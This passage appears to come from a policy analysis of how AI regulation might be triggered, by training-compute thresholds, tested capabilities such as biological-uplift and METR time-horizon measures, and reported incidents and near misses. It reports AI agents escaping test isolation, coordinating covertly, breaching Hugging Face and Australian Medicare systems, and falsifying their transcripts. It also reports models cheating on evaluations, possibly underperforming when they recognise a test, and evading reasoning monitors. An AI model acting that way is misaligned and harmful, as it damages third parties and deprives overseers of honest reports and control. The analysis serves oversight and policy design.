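The last column gives the lead time gained by setting a lower threshold. Europe's threshold is a tenth of California's. If both had initially covered models with the same ability, Europe's would keep covering them for between one and two years after California's had stopped, at the threefold and sixfold rates.

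California's law, enacted in 2025, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's 2023 order. An ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would take about 4 × 10^24 by October 2026 if the compute required fell threefold each year, or 5 × 10^23 if it fell sixfold.

A government shouldn't automatically lower its compute threshold as fast as training becomes more efficient. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall, because society may get better at defending itself and testers may find that models above the threshold are safe. A lower threshold also covers start-ups and universities.

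### What recent models do to the filter

More training compute no longer reliably means a more capable model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released that February, because it put more effort into the stages after pre-training. A compute threshold set between the two would catch GPT-4.5 but miss GPT-5, the stronger model. This problem doesn't arise for a threshold well below the frontier, which would catch both.

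Developers can also make a model more capable when it runs, for instance by letting it work longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model below a threshold match those above it. It includes a chart from the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, in which performance keeps rising as the compute used to run the model grows 10,000-fold. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for later improvements, but that margin may not be enough.

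Using more compute at run time has limits. Users have to pay for it again with every task, and a model of GPT-4's generation would waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But legislators can't easily add run-time compute to the count, because the total would then depend on how people use the model, which the developer doesn't know when it plans the training run.

Some harms don't require a large model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulates a disinformation campaign using models that fall below the EU compute threshold and run on hardware not subject to export controls. The simulated campaign was about the size of one linked to the Brexit referendum, which had 50,000 to 100,000 posts. According to the paper, limits on compute still restrain threats that grow with scale, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance. Disinformation campaigns of this size need a different kind of rule, because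 any compute threshold low enough to cover the models they use would also cover a great many harmless ones.

Training compute has become harder to check from outside. Developers of closed models rarely publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate it, and many of the closed models of 2026 have no public compute estimate. Regulators can demand the figure, but independent researchers cannot, and they would need it to compare compute with ability and work out where the threshold belongs.

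This evidence supports Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are weak, but it barely weakens the narrower claim that officials should hear about a very large training run before it starts. A threshold is good at finding the richest developers, who need to register only once to become known. It will mostly miss efficient followers and companies that adapt other people's models, so a government worried about those needs another way to cover them, such as the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

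### How many models a threshold catches

An agency also has to cope with the models that do cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many there will be. They assume that the world's AI compute grows about fourfold a year, assign 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, and divide that share among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

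| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, running total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, running total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, new each year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak support because they fitted the method to data that include those years. Their database leaves out less prominent models, which makes the medians more likely to be too low. But some of these models will never be sold in Europe or America, so the laws there will never apply to them.

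The forecasts suggest that lowering the threshold tenfold would add less administrative work than one might expect. Moving from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would roughly triple the number of models covered at the end of 2026, and only double it at the end of 2028.

The bottom row is for a threshold that moves with the frontier. It gives an agency a steady workload of about 15 new models a year, and Hooker recommends something similar, a threshold that adjusts to each year's models. The drawback is that a model can fall out of scope while remaining just as dangerous. A planned run of 10^26 operations is in scope while the largest model so far took 5 × 10^26, but out of scope once somebody has trained one with 2 × 10^27. A moving threshold suits a government that wants to see the newest models early. If the aim is to keep a particular ability away from criminals, the threshold has to fall as the compute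 needed for that ability falls.

### Who can change the numbers

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend its training compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons, but sets no date or measurement that would oblige the Commission to act. Heim and Koessler object to the hardware reason because cheaper hardware changes who can afford to cross the threshold, not how risky a model above it is. The Commission appears not to have used the power, and the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

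In California, only the Legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). The California Department of Technology will instead make a yearly recommendation on the definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until the start of June 2026. In August, the state's register still showed no filing under the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

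The department's instructions give it reason to keep compute as a trigger. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler claim these three advantages for compute over tests of ability. If the department proposes a lower compute threshold and the Legislature takes a year to adopt it, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen another threefold to sixfold by then.

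Federal policy has provided for updates, but none has been made. Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to revise its technical conditions regularly, but the threshold was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Kill Switch bill goes further. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update by rule which companies and systems it covers, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary could narrow the coverage or widen it, since the bill makes the burden on small businesses one of the factors to weigh.

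None of these four clauses ties the threshold to a measurement. A legislature could instead write the adjustment into the law, such as by dividing the threshold by three each January unless the regulator publishes reasons for a different figure. Starting from 10^26 in 2027, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029. A developer planning a training run could still work out in advance whether the law would apply.

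## Tested capabilities as triggers

Compute thresholds are based on how much computing went into a model, but officials need tests to learn what the model can do. A capability threshold ties a duty to the results of those tests. If a model has a specified ability, its developer must put specified safeguards in place and hold the model back until they are ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) is the best-known account of such rules. Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt it.

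Karnofsky offers the rule as a compromise between people who disagree about timing. Those who think a dangerous ability will come soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come can expect the rule to require little more than the tests.

### Building a biological-weapons threshold

A designer has to specify a harm scenario, the ability it requires, a test that stands in for that ability, a pass mark, and a rule for doubtful results.

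In Karnofsky's scenario, few people know how to make a biological or chemical weapon that could kill on a large scale, and very few of them want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone with access to the model. He treats this scenario as a hypothesis, since strict controls on DNA synthesis and other supplies, for example, might stop a would-be attacker with excellent advice.

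The definition of a capability trigger has to state who gets the help and how much. In Karnofsky's version, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. He imagines someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two biological and chemical thresholds, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its model reports, because novices and professionals need different help. A model crosses CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could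 use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

Nobody can test either ability directly, since a successful test would produce a weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitute tests, from the most realistic to the cheapest.

| Substitute | What testers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Give novices harmless tasks that resemble the hardest steps, with the model for some and without it for others | Slow and expensive |
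| Trial with a human adviser | Let novices consult an expert who plays the part of a future model | Tests no actual model, though it shows where advice helps most |
| Questions taken from such a trial | Ask the model what the novices asked the expert | Leaves out the practical work |
| Knowledge test | Ask the model about chemistry and biology | Far easier than advising a real project |

A low score on a quick test of biology knowledge is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser. But a high score proves little, since advising somebody through months of laboratory work takes more than knowing the answers. Once models do well on the knowledge tests, the developer needs a harder and slower test to judge whether they could give that kind of help.

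Testers can set the pass mark by comparing the model with a person who has no access to a model. Karnofsky would set the mark short of the dangerous ability, leaving a margin he calls a buffer. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer. The company removed the number in October 2024, arguing that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

The rule for doubtful results determines what happens when a model has passed the easy tests but nobody has finished the hard ones. OpenAI faced this situation in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice do severe biological harm, its definition of a "High" capability, but it applied the "High" rating and the matching safeguards as a precaution.

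### What the biological tests have found

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the company's thresholds, one reason was that the model gives specific, usable information that saves even experts a lot of time. CB-1 is about people with a basic technical background, so the finding depends on a judgement that the help experts get carries over to them.

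In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but acknowledged that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic had reworded the threshold two weeks earlier. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helps a capable team without replacing its top scientist could meet the old description but not the new one. A regulator could prevent this doubt by requiring a developer that rewords a threshold to report results under both versions for one round of tests.

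Outside testers don't always agree with the developer, or with each other. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in biology in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in the company's own tests the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the "High" material and slightly better on the harder "Critical" material. Among outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. If a rule didn't name a test in advance, a developer could defend almost any conclusion about whether the model had improved.

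### How the company frameworks have changed

Anthropic built its 2023 policy on the if-then principle that the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. By September 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published similar frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would adopt one. Karnofsky warned at the time that many of the tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived after another year or two.

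Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024. Its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, so it now requires a positive argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. In February 2026 it also stopped listing the safeguards that future levels of ability would need, and separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. (It dropped its pledge to pause in the same revision.)

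OpenAI's ratings have changed meaning too. Under the 2024 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI now rates the underlying ability and then matches the safeguards to it, which is why GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale with a "Critical" rating for cyberattacks. Anyone who compares ratings across these years has to check whether each rating took safeguards into account.

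This flexibility lets companies use better tests as they appear, but it makes a threshold harder for outsiders to apply. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

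In November, a measurement came in almost exactly at the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

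This reading would trigger a rule that applies whenever nobody can rule out a doubling, but not one that requires proof, since the true figure could well be 1.5. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already. METR cautions that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative.

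Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments require qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Governments could then block a release. He argues that a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have required the wrong things, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them.

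### How far to trust a time horizon

The time horizon is the most widely quoted capability measure, and a government could use it as a trigger for the month-long projects discussed earlier. METR's researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when the best models managed about 110 minutes. They time skilled people on each task, let a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes. In simplified form the curve is

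p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% one. If b is 0.86, for instance, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and succeeds on 20% of 60-hour tasks. A rule written in terms of "twelve-hour tasks" without a success rate could therefore refer to very different models.

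The estimates become unreliable near the top of the range, where the test suite has few tasks. METR's January 2026 suite increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but only five of its 228 tasks last at least 16 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

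Time horizon estimates are imprecise even below that ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about twelve times the bottom, or more than three and a half doublings. The interval is wide partly because METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks take a person. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for such errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The same correction might raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

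Cheating on tests makes the problem worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
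|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend. That conclusion may well have been right, but it relied on expert judgement, and a law that used the time horizon as its trigger would have had no usable measurement.

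A horizon also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. An official therefore cannot infer from a software horizon how well a model would guide somebody through laboratory work.

Even within software and AI research, real work is harder than METR's tests, whose tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of about three hours or less, though a model from the spring had already reached at least 16 hours on METR's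 tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the gap is growing and that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly misleading.

Naam's objection is strong if the trigger concerns automating a company's research, because the company needs its ordinary, messy tasks done. In that case, a trigger set on METR's scale would fire more than two doublings early. The objection is weaker for misuse, because a criminal can choose tasks that suit the model and discard the failures.

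METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week. If that second-hand figure is right, task length would have to double about twice more to reach the month-long project.

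### Why a test can read too low

A test result that is too low can leave everybody believing that the trigger is working, whereas one that is too high produces a false alarm, which somebody will probably notice and complain about.

Testers may fail to elicit a model's best performance. The model might do much better with different prompts, further training or more tools, and after release thousands of users will try all of these. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and spends much of that time finding a suitable set-up and fixing broken runs. Karnofsky proposes giving experienced researchers enough time and resources to draw out the model's best performance. Anthropic asks its testers to match the effort it expects from an adversary. Testers also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, because a model that refuses to answer a biology question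 may still be able to answer it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform differently. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz suspects that it explains the newer model's unimpressive biology scores. The evidence is consistent with that explanation, but also with little progress in biology and noisy tests.

Testers have some ways to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. In 2025 METR had an AI system look for signs of this in GPT-5's written reasoning, and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Together these checks made METR more confident in its measurements. Reading a model's reasoning works only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its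 predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. If the checks fail, officials should treat a low score as missing data, because it no longer shows that the model lacks the ability.

Finally, the test may be a poor substitute for real use. The best evidence on this in biology is a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. The trial found no significant effect on its main measure. This suggests that a model can answer biology questions well without making a beginner competent in the laboratory, and that knowledge tests alone would produce false alarms.

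The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. If one unaided novice in ten would succeed and a model doubled that rate, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference, at the usual standard of significance, only about 40% of the time. Mythos Preview and its successors have since overtaken the models used in the trial, so a regulator that took it as clearance for the models of late 2026 would be relying on a test of older models. The trial also tested novices, so it has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns teams with PhDs.

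### What each rule costs in false alarms

When a test result is uncertain, officials can act if they cannot rule out that the model has reached the trigger, if their best estimate is that it has, or only if they are sure it has. To compare these three rules, suppose the test has no systematic error and its random error has a standard deviation of one doubling, roughly what Opus 4.6's interval implies. Officials cannot rule it out when the top of the 95% interval is above the trigger, and they are sure when the bottom is.

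| Act when the trigger value is... | Chance of firing when the true horizon is a quarter of the trigger | Chance of not firing when the true horizon has just reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible to rule out | 48% | 2.5% |
| The best estimate | 2% | 50% |
| Certain | Under 0.01% | 97.5% |

The "cannot rule out" rule almost never misses, but it fires about half the time for a model two doublings short of the trigger. If horizons double every four months, that is eight months early. With a more precise test, whose error was half a doubling, the rule would typically fire only one doubling early. A developer that wants to avoid false alarms therefore has a reason to pay for better tests.

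In biology, a false alarm mainly harms legitimate researchers, because the safeguards may block their questions. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters, which makes a precautionary rating easier to justify.

The designer also has to say in advance how to score cheating. Suppose the trigger were 42 hours, a quarter of the month-long danger level. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, Opus 4.6 would have set it off in February 2026, because its interval reached 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested four months later, would not have set it off under METR's usual scoring, where its interval reached only 40 hours, but would have under either of the other two scoring methods. The higher reading is safer for a precautionary rule, since a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it without cheating. However, it gives a false alarm when a model is good at cheating and little else.

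Test results also go out of date, because developers improve models after release and new models appear. Anthropic at first retested every three months. In 2024 it moved to every six, or sooner if effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, because the shorter interval left its staff too little time to improve the tests. With a four-month doubling time, the best model's horizon grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. However, more frequent tests bring more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 10% with two tests and 19% with four. A regulator could run a cheap test every three months and order a full one only when the cheap test's result changes.

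Finally, the rule should call for a harder test before models reach the top of the old one. A sensible time to call for it is when the interval for the best model first extends past the longest tasks. For METR's suite, that happened in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, nine months before the new results came out. Several models should take both tests, because otherwise nobody can tell a jump in ability from a change of test.

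If the new test isn't ready in time, officials should treat a score at the ceiling as if the model had reached the trigger. With a ceiling of 16 hours and a trigger of 42, this rule would fire the trigger up to 1.4 doublings early, which is between five and six months. Without the rule, the result would stay at "at least 16 hours" however capable the models became, and the trigger would never fire.

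## Incidents and near misses as triggers

AI incidents show what models do outside the conditions that testers choose. They also show how well a developer's own security holds and what happens when many copies of a model work at once. Unlike tests, incidents have no top score beyond which they stop measuring improvement. But a government that waits for an incident before acting may act only after the harm it wanted to prevent has occurred.

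*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, a November 2026 note from the law firm Baker Botts, observes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories recently disclosed caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. Several American laws and bills define a catastrophe at about that level, so a trigger set there would not have fired. The incidents of 2026 are useful as a signpost only if a government also counts near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

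### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". OpenAI had isolated about 1,200 agents from the internet and from each other, but they got round both barriers. METR, which investigated the episode in August, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

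About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and compromised part of its infrastructure. Some agents also falsified the transcripts of their own work. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked.

The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the episode had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents.

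OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill. The breach revealed failures of isolation and monitoring, which a hacking score does not measure.

The breach also set off a political response, although no government had named such an event as a trigger. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from the same week, grew out of a draft published in June, so not everything that followed was a result of the breach. California's governor ordered new safety recommendations in September and released them in November. Four months after the breach, the state had proposals but no new duty to report such an event.

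### Why near misses give more time

Near misses usually outnumber the accidents that share their causes, so a count of them rises sooner. Suppose AI agents produce 50 near misses for every serious accident (an invented figure), and a government acts on the third near miss. Each event has a 50 in 51 chance of being a near miss, so the chance that the trigger fires before the first accident is (50/51)^3, or 94%.

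If developers report only one near miss in five, officials see ten for every accident, and the chance that three reports arrive before the first accident falls to (10/11)^3, or 75%. Acting on the first report would recover most of the loss, because that report would come before the first accident 91% of the time. Weak reporting therefore forces a government to choose between a trigger that is more likely to come too late and one that relies on very little evidence.

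These figures cover only the firing of the trigger, and the response takes longer. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *US House panels to consider sweeping aviation safety reforms* (Shepardson, 2026) describes two bills that followed. Neither had become law fourteen months after the collision. Both set a deadline of the end of 2031 for fitting safety equipment to aircraft, almost seven years after the collision.

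Near misses are weak evidence about accidents with different causes. A swarm of agents that escapes from a hacking test reveals little about whether a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon. A failed attempt to make one may also leave nothing for a developer to report. Officials can count near misses to monitor the risks of loss of control and cyberattacks, but they will have to rely mostly on tests for biological weapons.

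### What developers must report

The table compares the main reporting duties. The EU entries draw on the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers. For California's SB 53, the description of what counts as an incident comes from the Institute, and the deadlines come from Counsel Stack's copy of the law. The last row follows the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July.

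| Rule | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
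| SB 53 | Theft of model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| California's proposal, November 2026 | More kinds of incident, not yet drafted as law | AI developers, to the state | 48 hours |
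| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incidents outside structured testing, which officials would define by rule | Covered companies, to the Department of Homeland Security | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception, as in SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

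The FRONTIER Act goes furthest on near misses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the Act's four kinds of incident require no harm. A developer could therefore face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report a loss of control that hurt nobody, and each further day without a report would count as a separate violation.

Representative Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is revising it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would expand incident reporting, but that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. She published a summary on 19 November but had still not published the text a week later.

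Other proposals would alert officials to a danger before any incident. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers to report a model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

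### Would the breach have counted?

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, which rules out three of SB 53's four categories. The fourth might apply, because agents falsified transcripts and escaped their developer's controls. But the developer would have to decide whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the Institute for Law & AI thinks no developer can make that judgement with confidence. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor asked for a wider definition so that it would cover hacks like this one.

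It is just as doubtful that the European definition applies. Of its four kinds of harm, only serious harm to property could plausibly fit, and the Institute reads "property" as physical objects. The European Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does much the same. One example in the guidelines is a model copying its own weights, from which the Institute infers that a breach can count when the model is the attacker and not just the target.

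Neither document binds a court, but OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. It apparently did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. A regulator that counted European reports would have recorded only one of these two attacks.

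The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the breach, which began inside a test. According to Broadband Breakfast, a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The exemption is reasonable because testers provoke dangerous behaviour all the time, and reporting all of it would make other incidents harder to notice. A better rule would exempt whatever stays inside the test environment and require a report once anything reaches somebody else's computers.

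Whether an incident must be reported can also depend on which model was involved. Like the Kill Switch bill, the European duty may not cover an unreleased model on its own. The Institute thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's role is the more natural basis for a European report, which should also cover the internal model. It is unclear from public information whether the internal model passed SB 53's compute threshold. The Institute would therefore tie the duty to the developer, which would have to report incidents with any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training.

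The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the breach as a loss of control if the model passed the compute threshold. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of agents it could have switched off.

The Institute recommends that California list observable events: a model getting round its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, unauthorised access to unreleased weights, and damage to critical infrastructure. Developers would report these whether or not harm resulted, along with near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety. The listed events make a better trigger because different companies can count them in the same way. Reports that depend on a developer's opinion are useful as early warning, but a rise in them might mean only that one company has become more cautious.

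### Eighty-four days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and Australia's government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the breach, depending on when in August it did so, and the Australian government heard about it between 10 and 40 days after that. All the deadlines in the table that are counted in hours or days start when the developer discovers an incident, or has reason to believe one has occurred, so they limit only the delay after discovery.

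| Deadline, counted from discovery | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Report due 59 days after the breach | Due 89 days after |
| 72 hours | 47 days after | 77 days after |
| 48 hours | 46 days after | 76 days after |

California's proposal to shorten the incident reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would save at most 13 days. That would be useful, but faster detection could save several weeks. The Institute for Law & AI therefore wants any wider definition of an incident to come with a duty to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that duty, a shorter deadline gives developers a reason not to look for them.

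Daily fines have the same weakness. If OpenAI had owed American officials a report under the FRONTIER Act and sent it on 10 September, its maximum penalty would have been between $7 million and $37 million, depending on when it discovered the incident. It would not have been fined for the weeks before the discovery.

The duties in the table require companies to report to American and European regulators, so a company could meet all of them without telling the Australian government that somebody had opened its files. OpenAI has not said whether it reported this breach to the AI Office.

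Like the Medicare case, Anthropic's involved a long delay. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. The Hugging Face case was much quicker, but there too the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A government can shorten such delays by taking reports from victims as well as developers. California's *SB 53* lets members of the public submit reports, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally.

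When an incident serves as a trigger, the delay in reporting it is part of the lead time. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 60% in 84 days. A government that planned on hearing about the incident within 15 days would have expected growth of 9%.

### Getting developers to report

Developers have good reason to keep quiet about a near miss, since outsiders may never find out. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups said that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit may make developers hesitate to disclose future incidents voluntarily.

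Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation. It removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

AI law could copy two parts of the practice. People who report quickly get protection, and the body that collects the reports does not punish anyone. A government could offer developers the same terms for near misses while fining those that conceal them. Under the EU's code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the developer gets no immunity. The Institute suggests the AI Office could go a little further and treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

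The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot who reports a mistake is protecting a licence, while an AI company also has to consider customers, investors and lawsuits. Its staff may be more willing to report than the company is. California's expert panel recommends extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, which would give officials a second source of reports.

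Reports also have to reach people who can use them. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, which may encourage candour, but the state cannot pass a report on to other developers who might make the same mistake. The Institute proposes confidential alerts to those developers.

### Rates and severity classes

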